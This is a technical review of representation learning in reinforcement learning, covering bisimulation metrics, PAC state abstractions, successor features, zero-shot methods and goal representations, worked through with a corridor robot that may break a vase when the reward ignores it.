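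Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control suite, a standard set of movement tasks. A reconstruction method called SLAC generally did best with plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the methods based on reconstruction or contrastive learning when natural videos played in the background.

They also trained agents to drive on a simulated highway. DBC travelled 179 metres per episode on average, compared with 123 for soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that here learned directly from the pixels, and 107 for DeepMDP. However, DBC crashed harder than DeepMDP, scoring 2,673 against 1,958 on the paper's measure of crash intensity. The reward function penalised crashes only lightly, since the penalty for an impact of 10,000 newton-seconds was equal to the reward for one metre of progress.

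### Before the first reward

The target distance depends on differences in reward, so it contains little information when rewards are rare. Until the corridor robot first reaches row 10, every reward in its memory is zero. The target for any pair is then γ times the distance between the predicted next embeddings. An encoder that maps every image to the same point fits these targets perfectly, because 0 = 0 + 0.9 × 0.

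Training also tends to move towards that solution. If the predicted next embeddings are never farther apart than the current ones, each full round of fitting shrinks the largest distance between embeddings by at least 10 per cent. After 20 rounds, at most about an eighth of the original distance is left.

If no reward so far distinguishes any two images, an encoder that gives them all the same embedding is consistent with its data. But the policy has to explore using those embeddings. In a maze, an agent whose embeddings have collapsed must behave the same way at every junction, which makes it less likely to find the reward that would separate the embeddings. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong describe this premature collapse, note that nearly constant rewards can also cause it, and identify the opposite failure, in which embeddings grow without limit.

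They cap the length of the embeddings to stop the growth. They also add two signals that prevent collapse and don't need the task reward. One is a bonus for reaching states that the agent's model predicted badly, which encourages exploration. The other is an inverse model that has to predict the agent's action from two successive embeddings, so the encoder must keep information about what the agent controls. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) goes further and bases the whole distance on what the agent can control, without using reward.

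Echchahed and Castro's practical advice follows the same line. They recommend metric-based methods where rewards are frequent, and auxiliary tasks where they are sparse.

### How much does the metric itself contribute?

An agent trained with a bisimulation loss usually has other losses as well, so a high score does not show that the metric helped. Luo and colleagues set out to separate the contributions. They compared five methods:

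- DBC uses the loss described above, together with reward prediction and next-embedding prediction.
- DBC-normed adds Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong's cap on embedding length. The study left out their exploration bonus and inverse model, so it did not test their remedies for collapse.
- MICo compares randomly sampled next states, which is cheaper than computing a Wasserstein distance. As a result, even identical states can have a distance above zero.
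- SimSR measures the angle between embeddings, gives every embedding a length of 1, and also predicts the next embedding.
- RAP corrects the reward difference for randomness in the agent's choice of actions, and also predicts rewards and next embeddings.

SAC and DeepMDP, which have no metric loss, served as baselines.

The study covered 370 combinations of task and noise, all based on the DeepMind Control suite. In 20 tasks the agent received the robot's true state with 2 to 128 random numbers appended. In 14 others it received images with a clean background, a still picture, a video or random pixel noise. Six of the state tasks also had a harder variant, in which a fixed matrix mixed the true state with the noise so that every input contained some of both. The researchers also tested the image agents on backgrounds that were absent from training.

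To measure directly how well an encoder removes noise, they defined a denoising factor:

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

Pos is the average distance between the embeddings of two observations that share the same relevant state but have different noise. Neg is the average distance between the embeddings of two randomly chosen observations. If Pos is 1 and Neg is 3, the factor is 0.5. An encoder scores 1 if it removes all the noise and keeps the relevant state, and 0 if changing the noise moves the embedding as far, on average, as switching to a random observation.

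SimSR did best in most of the state tasks and RAP in most of the image tasks. DBC was consistently the worst, despite its good results in the original paper. SAC and DeepMDP did well in both settings, and grey video backgrounds, the usual test in this literature, were not much harder for them than clean ones, so good scores on that test are weak evidence that an agent needs a metric loss.

RAP's success is also weak evidence for metric learning. Luo and colleagues, who copied RAP's settings from its published code, note that one setting nearly turns metric learning off.

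Much of SimSR's advantage came from other components. When the researchers removed next-embedding prediction from a version of SimSR, its performance dropped sharply. They also gave every method layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each embedding to a common range. The table shows their published results, averaged over six state tasks with 32 noise inputs of standard deviation 8. The maximum score is 1,000.

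| Method | Metric loss | Original | With layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | No | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | Yes | 226 | 312 |
| DBC-normed | Yes | 520 | 570 |
| MICo | Yes | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | Yes | 399 | 491 |
| SimSR | Yes | 776 | 772 |

With this one change, DeepMDP went from second-worst to level with SimSR. SimSR gained nothing, probably because it already normalises its embeddings.

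These scores still mix the effects of several losses, and the denoising factor also depends on which states an agent visits. The researchers therefore tested the metrics in what they call the isolated metric estimation setting. A SAC agent with its own encoder collected the data, and a second encoder, which did not influence the agent's behaviour, learned from the same data using only the metric loss.

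In this setting, the metric losses removed some noise, but less than next-embedding prediction alone did, and layer normalisation widened the gap. Adding a metric loss to next-embedding prediction generally did not improve the denoising factor.

These results are compatible with the theory of bisimulation. Luo and colleagues prove that the exact metric gives a distance of zero to any two observations that differ only in noise, but the five methods only approximate that metric, or a related metric that is easier to compute, using old data and imperfect models. The experiments also cover only continuous control, mostly locomotion, with one base algorithm. In these settings, though, the case for adding a metric loss is weak. On images, a DBC update takes about twice as long as a SAC update, while a DeepMDP update takes 1.4 times as long.

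### Details that the reward ignores

Removing information that doesn't affect the reward is useful only if the reward covers everything the designer cares about. Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact bisimulation embedding keeps information about every variable that influences the reward, directly or through other variables. They reused an encoder trained for walking to teach a simulated robot to stand and to run, which depend on much the same variables. But they note that the encoder would not help with picking up objects, because it would have learned to discard information about them.

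The same applies to the vase in the corridor. As long as the reward depends only on the row, an accurate metric loss pulls together the embeddings of a whole vase and a broken one, as well as those of the three cells in each row.

Suppose the designer then adds the earlier penalty of 4 for entering the vase's cell but retrains only the policy. The robot can't learn to step aside just from the middle of row 5, because all three cells have the same embedding. Retraining the encoder as well would help only after the robot had entered the vase's cell at least once. Until then, its memory contains no penalty, and the metric loss still treats the vase as irrelevant.

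Luo and colleagues' denoising factor would not reveal this problem. In their model, noise is whatever changes independently of the agent's actions and never affects the reward. That includes the television's static but not the vase, which the robot can break. An encoder could therefore score well by removing all the static, whether or not it kept the vase.

Their other results suggest that, in practice, encoders may keep more than the reward requires. Next-embedding prediction, whose loss does not refer to the reward, did most of the denoising. An encoder trained this way can keep information about a vase whose condition is predictable, although nothing forces it to. Designers can also train encoders without any task reward, or use people's judgements of which situations are alike.

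Linear probing, one of the evaluation methods Echchahed and Castro describe, tests what information an encoder has kept. The designer freezes the encoder and trains a simple classifier to predict a known fact from the embeddings, such as whether the vase is whole. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the embeddings contain that information, though the policy may not use it. The designer has to label the images first, so probing only tests for facts the designer has already thought of, such as the state of the vase.

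## Does an abstraction learned for one task still work when the reward changes?

In the empty corridor with no discount, a robot that sees only its row can earn the full 10 from every start. Suppose it learns to do so, and the designer then puts a vase in column 2 of row 5 and deducts 5 whenever the robot enters that cell. A robot that sees all 30 cells can step around the vase and still earn 10.

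A robot that sees only its row and follows a deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given row. It must go forward in every row from 1 to 9, because it would never leave a row in which it always moved left or right. It therefore breaks the vase whenever it starts in column 2, which happens in a third of runs. Over all runs, it earns an average of (10 + 5 + 10)/3 = 8.33. More training would not help, because the old policy is still the best deterministic policy based on rows alone.

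A randomised policy can do better. Suppose that in row 4 the robot moves left with probability 99 per cent and forward with probability 1 per cent. Repeated moves to the left will nearly always bring it to column 1 before it goes forward, even though it can't see its column, so it breaks the vase in only about 0.7 per cent of runs and earns 9.97 on average. Lowering the chance of going forward brings the average closer to 10, but it never reaches 10. In an MDP some deterministic policy is always optimal, but that result doesn't apply here because the row is not a Markov state.

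The drawback is that the robot spends about 100 moves in row 4. Without a discount, this delay doesn't reduce the value, but with γ = 0.9 it would remove more than nine-tenths of it. A robot that could count its moves would avoid both problems by going left twice in row 1 and then forward.

### Merging only what is safe in most tasks

If an agent will face many tasks, the designer can choose the abstraction with all of them in mind. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Arumugam, Lehnert and Littman, 2018) proposes a way to do this. In its setting, the states and actions stay the same, and each task has a reward function and a transition function drawn from a fixed distribution D.

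They define a PAC state abstraction, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term from learning theory. It merges two states only if a merging condition, such as equal optimal Q-values, holds for that pair in nearly all tasks. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw m tasks from D and solve each one.
2. For every pair of states, record the share of tasks in which the condition holds.
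3. Merge the pair if this share is at least 1 − δ.

The number of tasks must satisfy

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / ε²

where ε is the error allowed in the recorded share and δ also limits the chance of a larger error. For δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this gives ln(20)/0.0025, or about 1,200 tasks. (Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses, would need only half as many.)

The groups must also be consistent. Within a single task, sorting Q-values into intervals of fixed width, as described earlier, ensures this. Abel calls such an abstraction transitive and proves that it needs at most 2^|A| times as many groups as the smallest abstraction with the same tolerance, where |A| is the number of actions. With four actions, that is a factor of 16. However, combining tasks can make the groups inconsistent. If s₁ and s₂ fail the merging condition in one tenth of tasks, and s₂ and s₃ fail it in a different tenth, s₁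 and s₃ may fail it in a fifth.

### What the guarantee covers

If the merging condition loses at most τ in a single task, Abel's proof bounds the expected loss over tasks drawn from D:

expected loss ≤ (1 − 3δ) τ + 3δ V_max

V_max is the largest possible value. The printed theorem also multiplies the first term by ε, but the proof doesn't support that factor. With V_max = 10, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 3. Lowering the bound to 0.3 requires δ = 0.01, which takes about 53,000 solved tasks if ε is also 0.01.

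The proof also applies the error rate for one pair of states to the whole task, which can be far too optimistic. Suppose a much longer corridor has 100 rows where a vase might stand, and each task places one vase in column 2 of a randomly chosen row. With no discount, merging the cells of any particular row is unsafe in only about 3 tasks in 100, so every such merger passes the test with δ = 0.1. But every task has a vase, so a robot that starts in column 2 and sees only rows will hit it and lose 5 each time, although the bound is 3. A much smaller δ would prevent this, but the procedure would then reject the mergers.

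Even when the bound holds, it limits only the average loss over tasks. If a vase appears in row 5 in 5 per cent of tasks, merging by row will very probably pass the test. The average loss over all tasks is 0.08, but in tasks with a vase it is 1.67. If D contains no vases and the designer later adds one, the guarantee does not cover the new task. The robot will sometimes receive an unexpected −5, but it will not change its behaviour if it has stopped learning.

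The procedure also assumes an oracle that determines, for every sampled task, whether two states meet the merging condition. In a blog post also called *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Abel describes this oracle as unrealistic and the experiments as too simple to support substantive conclusions.

In one experiment, agents moved through four rooms on an 11-by-11 grid, with the goal in one of three corners. They could also change the colour of each cell, which had no effect on the task. Q-learning earned more reward on average when it used PAC abstractions, which could ignore the colour. On a 15-by-15 grid without colours, the PAC abstractions reduced about 200 states to about 150 and barely affected learning, whereas an abstraction that treated each room as a single state ruined learning.

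Asadi, Abel and Littman (2020), in *Learning State Abstractions for Transfer in Continuous Control*, extended the idea to continuous states. They trained an abstraction that turns those states into discrete ones and reused it on unseen tasks, where tabular Q-learning could learn effectively.

An abstraction that permits good behaviour can still prevent an agent from learning it. Abel demonstrates this with R-Max, an algorithm that explores by treating actions it hasn't tried enough as highly rewarding. Three states form a line, and the agent can go left, go right or stay. Staying in either of the first two states gives a reward of 0.001, while staying in the third gives the maximum reward. The abstraction merges the first two states. R-Max tries left, right and stay in turn, which moves the agent back and forth between the first two states without ever reaching the third. It then estimates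 that no action leaves the merged state and keeps collecting 0.001 per step, although continuing to go right would have taken it to the third state.

### Rewards as weighted features

Successor features offer another way to prepare for new rewards. The designer chooses a set of features instead of deciding which states to merge, and assumes that every future reward is a weighted sum of those features. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trace how this idea developed into several later methods.

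Let f₁, …, f_d be features of a single move, and let c₁, …, c_d be the weights for the current task:

R(s, a, s′) = c₁ f₁(s, a, s′) + … + c_d f_d(s, a, s′)

The weights are constant over time, so they can come outside the expectation in an action's value:

Q_π(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t Σ_i c_i f_i,t ] = Σ_i c_i E[ Σ_t γ^t f_i,t ] = Σ_i c_i ψ_i(s, a)

Here f_i,t is the value of feature i at step t. The successor feature ψ_i(s, a) is the expected discounted total of feature i when the agent takes action a in s and then follows π. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the weights. An agent can learn it in the same way as a value, because it obeys the same kind of recursion:

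ψ_i(s, a) = E[ f_i(s, a, s′) + γ ψ_i(s′, a′) ]

where a′ is the action π chooses in s′. When a new task arrives, the agent only needs to multiply the stored successor features by the new weights.

In the corridor, suppose one feature is 1 when the robot reaches row 10 and the other is 1 when it enters the vase's cell. Suppose also that γ = 0.9 and the robot has stored the successor features of one policy, "always forward". The table shows these successor features for two first moves from the middle cell of row 4, just before the vase.

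| First move | Exit feature | Vase feature | Value, weights 10 and 0 | Value, weights 10 and −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.59 | 1 | 5.90 | 0.90 |
| Left | 0.53 | 0 | 5.31 | 5.31 |

Forward is better with no penalty. A penalty of 5 makes left better, and the robot can work this out without further training.

If the agent has stored several policies, it can compare their values for every action and take the action with the highest one:

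π(s) = argmax_a max_j Σ_i c_i ψ_i^j(s, a)

Here j indexes the stored policies. This method is called generalised policy improvement. If the successor features are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. It can also be better than all of them, as in the table, where the only stored policy never steps aside.

However, the resulting policy need not be optimal. Di Ventura and colleagues bound the loss by the sum of three terms. The first depends on how far the new task's weights are from those of the nearest task with a stored optimal policy. The second measures how much of the reward the features fail to express, and the third measures errors in the learned successor features. Storing more policies can reduce the first term and more training can reduce the third, but neither affects the second.

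### Rewards outside the span

The span of a set of features is the set of rewards that a weighted sum of those features can express exactly. If the true reward lies outside the span, the usual approach is to choose the weights that minimise the average squared error over a sample of moves.

Suppose "exit reached" is the only feature. Least squares gives it the weight

c = E[f R] / E[f²] = 10

because every move with f = 1 earns 10. When the robot enters the vase's cell, f is 0, so no choice of weight can represent the −5 there. The fitted reward is 10 for reaching the exit and nothing for breaking the vase.

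With γ = 0.9, the robot therefore values going forward from the middle of row 4 at 5.90, when the true value is 0.90, so it goes straight through the vase. Without a discount, it predicts a return of 10 from every start but earns 8.33 on average, the same as the robot that saw only rows. This robot's state distinguishes all 30 cells, including the one with the vase, but its features lose that distinction.

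The agent will optimise the fitted reward without any warning that it differs from the specified one. A designer could find a clue by checking the regression's mean squared error, which is 0.25 instead of zero if 1 per cent of the sampled moves enter the vase's cell. But if none of them do, the error is zero even though the two rewards differ.

A feature that partly overlaps with the vase can distort the reward in a different way. Suppose the designer adds a feature for entering row 5, and the sampled moves enter its three cells equally often. Least squares spreads the vase penalty over the row, giving a penalty of 1.67 per entry. Because this penalty is the same in every column, the robot still has no reason to step aside. If the true penalty were 40, the penalty per entry would be 13.3, more than the exit is worth, and the robot would never cross row 5 even though it could do so safely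 in either outer column.

### Zero-shot reinforcement learning

A designer who chooses features by hand must anticipate what future rewards will depend on. Zero-shot reinforcement learning tries to avoid this by learning features or policies that suit a wide range of rewards. The agent first trains without knowing its future tasks. It then receives a reward function and must produce a good policy without further training or planning. In a simple case, the reward function specifies a new goal state, but it can also assign different rewards to many states.

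Universal successor features train one network to represent the optimal policies for many weights. The network takes the weights as input, so the agent doesn't have to search through stored policies. According to Di Ventura and colleagues, this removes the first term of the earlier bound but may make the successor features less accurate, especially for weights that training covered poorly. The reward must still lie in the span of the features.

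Forward-backward representations avoid choosing reward features in advance. They start from the successor measure, which records how much discounted time the agent can expect to spend in each future state. Let m(s, a, x) be this quantity for a future state x, divided by how often x occurs in the training data. The method approximates it with two learned vectors:

m(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(x)

F describes where the agent will go from s after taking action a, B describes the state x, and z is a vector that identifies the policy. If the reward depends only on the state, the value of an action is the average of m times the reward over the training data:

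Q(s, a) = E_x[ m(s, a, x) R(x) ] ≈ F(s, a, z) · E_x[ B(x) R(x) ]

For a new reward R, the agent averages B(x)R(x) over its data to get a vector z, then in each state s picks the action a with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. If the learned representation, F and B, is exact, this policy is optimal for any bounded reward.

However, in a corridor with 30 cells, the vectors need 30 components to represent the successor measure exactly, so shorter vectors can only approximate it. The training data also affect z. If the robot never entered the vase's cell during training, the penalty doesn't contribute to the average, so z is the same with or without it.

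In functional reward encoding, one network compresses a sample of states and their rewards into a short vector, and a policy learns to act with that vector as input. Training uses goal-reaching rewards, linear rewards and rewards produced by random neural networks. How well the agent generalises depends on whether these training rewards resemble those of the tasks it will face.

Researchers see zero-shot learning as a possible way to build behavioural foundation models, which would learn many behaviours in advance and adapt them to new tasks. Di Ventura and colleagues compared the sources of error in zero-shot methods on a 104-state version of Four Rooms, which is small enough to compute each error exactly. The methods had similar total errors and differed mainly in where those errors came from. For example, a method that doesn't fit rewards to fixed features can still lose accuracy when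 it compresses the successor measure.

### Which features should an agent learn?

Touati and colleagues compared several kinds of features in 2023 and found that forward-backward representations and Laplacian eigenfunctions performed best on average. The Laplacian eigenfunctions an agent uses as features are the patterns over states that change least from one step to the next under a reference policy.

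These patterns represent broad differences well, such as one end of the corridor being better than the other, but they can fail to represent the penalty for a vase. Suppose the reference policy moves in random directions and the run doesn't end at row 10. The 12 slowest patterns then vary along the corridor's length, from left to right, or both. All those that vary from left to right are zero in the middle column, so they can't help represent a penalty there. Even with 12 features for a world of 30 cells, the fitted penalty depends only on the row, so the robot again has no reason to step aside.

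In *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, Ollivier (2025) derives the best features for three kinds of random reward: independent random rewards everywhere, a reward at one random goal, and a few rewards of random size and sign in random places. The same features are best for all three.

The reward functions that most affect the choice of action, relative to their size, depend on the discount factor γ. In a deterministic world with γ close to 1, these are patterns that vary over long distances, although they are generally not Laplacian eigenfunctions. With γ close to 0, fine local detail matters most, because the agent only needs to compare its immediate options.

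These results rely on strong assumptions and apply only to policies that stay close to a reference policy. Ollivier also gives no algorithm for learning the features. By design, the three kinds of reward may place a reward or penalty anywhere the training data cover, so a vase gets no special treatment. These models therefore leave out what a designer may know about future tasks. A designer who knows that those tasks will involve fragile objects could reasonably add a feature for breakage, even if it would rank low on Ollivier's list.

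Ollivier also shows that one obvious check cannot identify good features. The Bellman gap measures how far a value estimate is from satisfying its own recursion. For the first two kinds of random reward, its expected squared size is

number of state-action pairs − number of features

as long as the features are linearly independent. The corridor has 30 cells and four actions, so the result for any 12 features is 120 − 12 = 108. A set that includes the vase and one that omits it get the same score, even though they can lead to very different behaviour.

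Successor features also assume that the environment stays the same. If a pillar replaces the vase, the stored features for "always forward" still predict that a robot in the middle of row 4 will reach the exit. New weights cannot correct this, because the error is in the prediction of where the robot will go.

### Moving to a larger version of the task

In the cases so far, keeping more distinctions between states has made transfer safer. Mustakim and Lehnert examined a case where extra distinctions do harm in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They kept the reward and the rules of the environment fixed but started the agent much farther from the goal.

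Their main example resembles the children's game of hot and cold. The agent moves on an infinite grid and cannot see its position. After each move, it learns only whether it is getting closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). Its abstract state is the last k actions and observations, so a larger k gives it more abstract states.

The training starts were within three steps of the goal. To build a policy without trial-and-error training, the researchers listed every recent history that could occur from these starts within a fixed number of steps and counted how often each action was optimal after it. The policy chose actions in proportion to these counts, or at random if a history was missing from the list. The researchers then tested it from starting points up to 50 steps from the goal and counted suboptimal moves.

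A history of four steps worked best. With one or two steps, the agent often lacked the information to tell which way the goal lay. With more than four, mistakes increased again because many of the histories it encountered in the larger task had never occurred in the smaller one. The policy still made few mistakes on the long histories that had occurred there. The total number of mistakes grew with the distance to the goal, but no faster.

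The paper's theory describes the same trade-off. Its bound on the loss includes the error from merging histories that should stay separate and the error from differences between the abstract training and test problems. Under a simple assumption about how often each task visits each abstract state, part of the second error is proportional to

(N − 1) / (T + N − 1)

where N is the number of abstract states and T is the number of training steps. After 100 steps, this fraction is about 0.07 for 8 abstract states and 0.91 for 1,000.

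In a second example, the agent starts on a line and sees a sign showing whether the goal is to the left or right. An agent that remembers only the sign needs just three abstract states and reaches the goal optimally from any distance. As the starting distance increases beyond what it saw in training, an agent that uses its entire history soon does no better than chance. But a small abstraction doesn't make up for missing experience. If every training start had shown the "right" sign, the agent would not have learned what to do when it saw "left".

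These experiments support using small abstractions to transfer across distances, but not across rewards, and Mustakim and Lehnert leave learning such abstractions to future work. In a corridor with 100 rows, a policy stored separately for each of the original 30 cells has no entry for row 57. If vases stand only in column 2, a policy with two abstract states can handle a corridor of any length by stepping left when a vase is directly ahead and going forward otherwise. But if no training task had penalised breaking a vase, the smallest abstraction that fitted those tasks would have a single state, and the robot would go forward through every vase in its way.

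## How should a goal be represented so that an agent can reach it?

Many robot tasks differ only in the outcome they require, such as which shelf a box should end up on. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single policy for a family of such tasks. The policy π(a | s, g) takes a goal g as input alongside the state s, so a designer can set a new task by changing g, without writing a new reward.

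Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, attach to every goal a yes-or-no test of whether a state achieves it. The agent receives −1 for every step it spends away from the goal and 0 once it arrives, so it does best by arriving quickly. If the shortest route takes d steps, the highest achievable value is

V*(s, g) = −(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ)

For the corridor robot, nine moves from row 10 with γ = 0.9, this is about −6.1.

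Such a test is usually easier to write than a detailed reward. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention an earlier project on stacking one brick on another, whose designers had to balance five fairly complicated terms in a cost function. Designing such a function takes expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task. A test only has to detect the finished stack, so it works even when nobody knows in advance what good behaviour looks like. In their robot experiments, agents also learned better from the plain test than from rewards that gave partial credit for getting closer.

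The drawback is that an agent learns very little until it first succeeds. Suppose the state is a string of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a particular string. With 50 bits there are about 10¹⁵ strings. An agent that starts by flipping bits at random will almost never reach the target, so every reward it receives is −1.

### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight relabelling gets around this by changing the goal after the attempt. Andrychowicz and colleagues compare it to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot failed, but the same movements would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. The simplest version has four steps:

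1. The agent pursues a goal g and stores every step it takes, together with g and the reward.
2. It looks at the state in which the attempt ended and finds a goal that this state achieves.
3. It stores the same steps a second time with that goal in place of g, and recalculates the rewards. The attempt now counts as a success.
4. It trains on both copies.

This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the world responds to them. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose, as Q-learning can.

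In the bit-flipping problem, a deep Q-learning agent could handle at most 13 bits without relabelling, but easily handled up to 50 with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects, and the policies worked on a physical arm.

Relabelling teaches the agent only about goals it has reached by accident. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching the task's goals through random exploration falls exponentially with their distance from the start. If those goals are too far away, the agent keeps learning only from failures.

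Many arrangements of a kitchen satisfy an everyday goal like "wash up the dishes", and one arrangement can satisfy several goals at once. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) says that hindsight relabelling assumes each state achieves exactly one goal. The original method requires only that some achieved goal be easy to find, but each relabelled copy still teaches the agent about just one goal.

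Matthews and colleagues instead built a network that outputs values for every goal at once, so that each step updates all of them. They tested it on Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, with 512 goals such as standing next to a tree or holding five pieces of wood. Training was only 34 per cent slower than learning about one goal at a time, whereas relabelling every step with every goal was 264 times slower than their method. The network beat standard goal-conditioned ones on the 512 goals but not on a simpler version with 136. Matthews and colleagues suspect that it suffers because it uses the goal only at the output, so the earlier layers must serve every goal equally. Training a standard network alongside it, with the all-goals network as a teacher, largely solved the problem.

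### What an end state leaves out

A goal of this kind specifies where the agent should end up but not how it gets there. Suppose the corridor has a vase in the middle cell of row 6, and the robot starts in the middle of row 1 with the goal "be in row 10". Going through the vase takes nine moves and going around it takes ten, so the robot does better by breaking the vase.

The designer can add the vase to the goal: "be in row 10 with the vase whole". Breaking the vase then puts the goal out of reach, so the robot goes around it. But this works only because a broken vase is still broken at the end. If the designer wants the robot to keep out of a room where someone is sleeping, no end state will show whether it went through. The designer also has to think of everything the robot should leave alone. Specifying one complete end state would include all of those things, but would also make the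 robot responsible for details that don't matter, such as the position of a curtain.

The 2020 survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* defines a goal more broadly, as a set of constraints on one or several consecutive states. Each goal consists of a compact description, which the policy receives, and a function that measures achievement. Such a function can cover part of the agent's path to the goal, and logical formulas can cover all of it, but the designer then has to write more and can make more mistakes.

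### Goals that are too fine or too coarse

Someone also has to choose the goal abstraction, and so decide which end states count as the same success. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives a useful condition: an abstract goal should correspond to all the ground states that are goals, and only those. An abstraction is too fine if it leaves out some real successes and too coarse if it includes failures.

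A photograph specifies a goal in too much detail. Suppose a designer photographs a cup on a shelf at noon and asks a robot to reproduce the image. In the evening, the robot can put the cup in exactly the right place and still fail because the light has changed. Pixels also measure progress poorly, since a moving shadow may change more of them than a moving cup. According to *Self-supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-centric Representations* (2020), raw camera images make learning hard because the reward has little to do with how far apart the underlying situations are.

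Accepting more end states can help. In *Wish you were here* (2021), a robot hand had to insert a 3.5 mm audio jack, and many slightly different final states counted as success. Training with a growing collection of these states was faster and more successful than training with a single target. But making every state the agent meets a goal loses most of the benefit of abstraction, according to *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (2023).

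A goal can be too coarse, as in Andrychowicz and colleagues' experiments with a simulated robot arm. The simulator's state included each object's position, rotation and velocity, but the goal specified only the position, within a small tolerance, so a box that arrived upside down counted as a success. That hardly matters for a box, but if the object were a glass vase, a heap of fragments at the target would also count. Hindsight relabelling would make the problem worse, because every attempt that broke the vase would be stored as a success at reaching the place where the pieces landed.

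### Describing a goal by its distances

After deciding which end states count as success, the designer must represent the goal in a form that a network can use. Coordinates or an image can work, but they may contain little information about how to reach the goal. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) propose describing a goal by how long it takes to reach from every state.

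Their measure is the temporal distance. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, then V*(s, g) is the discounted value of that single reward, and the distance is

d*(s, g) = log_γ V*(s, g)

In a deterministic world, the temporal distance between two states is the number of steps on the shortest path from one to the other. In the corridor with a pillar in the middle of row 5, the middle cells of rows 4 and 6 are two cells apart on the map, but their temporal distance is 4 because the robot has to go around the pillar.

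The dual representation of a goal g is the function that gives d*(s, g) for every state s. In the corridor this is a list of numbers, one for each cell the robot can occupy. The list contains enough information for optimal behaviour, since the agent can choose

π(s, g) = argmax_a E[ γ^d*(s′, g) ]

where s′ is the next state. The bracket equals V*(s′, g), so this rule picks the action with the highest optimal value. In a deterministic world, it means moving to the neighbour with the smallest number. From the middle of row 4, with the middle of row 6 as the goal, the cells on either side have distance 3 and the cell behind has distance 5. Going forward bumps into the pillar and leaves the robot at 4, so it steps to one side.

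Park and colleagues also prove that the representation ignores irrelevant noise. They assume that every observation comes from exactly one underlying state, and that reaching a goal means reaching its underlying state. Two photographs of the same arrangement in different light are then equally far from any starting point, so they have the same representation. The proof is short because this definition of reaching a goal already treats the two photographs as one goal. It shows that the distances don't depend on lighting once someone has decided that lighting is irrelevant to the goal.

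These distances depend on the dynamics of the world, not on any task reward, so the dual representation separates the goals "row 10, vase whole" and "row 10, vase broken". If the vase is already broken and the robot can't mend it, the first goal is infinitely far away and the second is not. A bisimulation metric for a reward that depends only on the row would merge the two goals.

### How the distances are learned, and how well they work

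Listing every distance is feasible only in small problems, so Park and colleagues approximate the distances instead. They work offline, so the agent learns from a fixed collection of past behaviour and can't try anything new. Their method first trains two networks, ψ and φ, so that the product ψ(s) · φ(g) approximates the optimal value of reaching g from s, which is a transformed version of the distance. This training uses implicit Q-learning, an algorithm whose loss favours the better outcomes in the data. The method then represents the goal by the vector φ(g), usually 256 numbers, and trains a separate policy that receives this vector.

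In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a button toggles it and its neighbours. In a preliminary test, an agent given exact distances in this puzzle learned faster and solved more boards than one that saw the raw boards. Each board already determined the distances, so they added no information, but they made the existing information easier to use.

The main experiments used 20 tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning. In some, a simulated point, four-legged "ant" or humanoid must reach a place in a maze. In others, a robot arm moves cubes and household objects or solves button puzzles. The table gives average success rates in per cent, and the figures in the last row are averages of the seven published scores. GCIVL, CRL and GCFBC are algorithms for training the final policy.

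| Tasks | Algorithm | Raw goals | Dual goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 with direct state readings | GCIVL | 34 | 41 |
| 13 with direct state readings | CRL | 33 | 39 |
| 13 with direct state readings | GCFBC | 20 | 23 |
| 7 with camera images | GCIVL | 38 | 30 |

The largest gains with GCIVL came in manipulation. Success rose from 35 to 60 per cent on a task with two cubes and from 46 to 72 on one with household objects. In a task where the ant dribbles a football, success fell from 47 to 31. Dual goals were more robust than raw ones to random noise in the test goals in three environments.

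The image results are less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. Dual goals matched or beat raw goals on five of the seven tasks but scored zero on the other two, both button puzzles, where raw goals scored 22 and 65 per cent. The cause may be how the network processes the goal rather than the distances. A policy with raw goals normally stacks the current image and the goal image and processes them together, while a separate goal representation forces the network to process them separately. When Park and colleagues made the raw-goal policy process them separately, it also scored zero on both puzzles. Matthews and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a network that added the goal only at the end.

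### Do more accurate distances help?

If describing distances well improves these agents, perfect distances should improve them further. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues tested this in five OGBench mazes in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (preprint, September 2026). They computed the exact shortest-path distances from up to 256 landmark states to every maze cell and used them in place of the learned vector φ(g), changing nothing else.

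With GCIVL, the average success rate was 48 per cent using the exact distances and 51 per cent using the learned ones. Across nine comparisons using GCIVL and CRL, the exact distances did better in two, the learned ones did better in one, and the other six showed no statistically clear difference.

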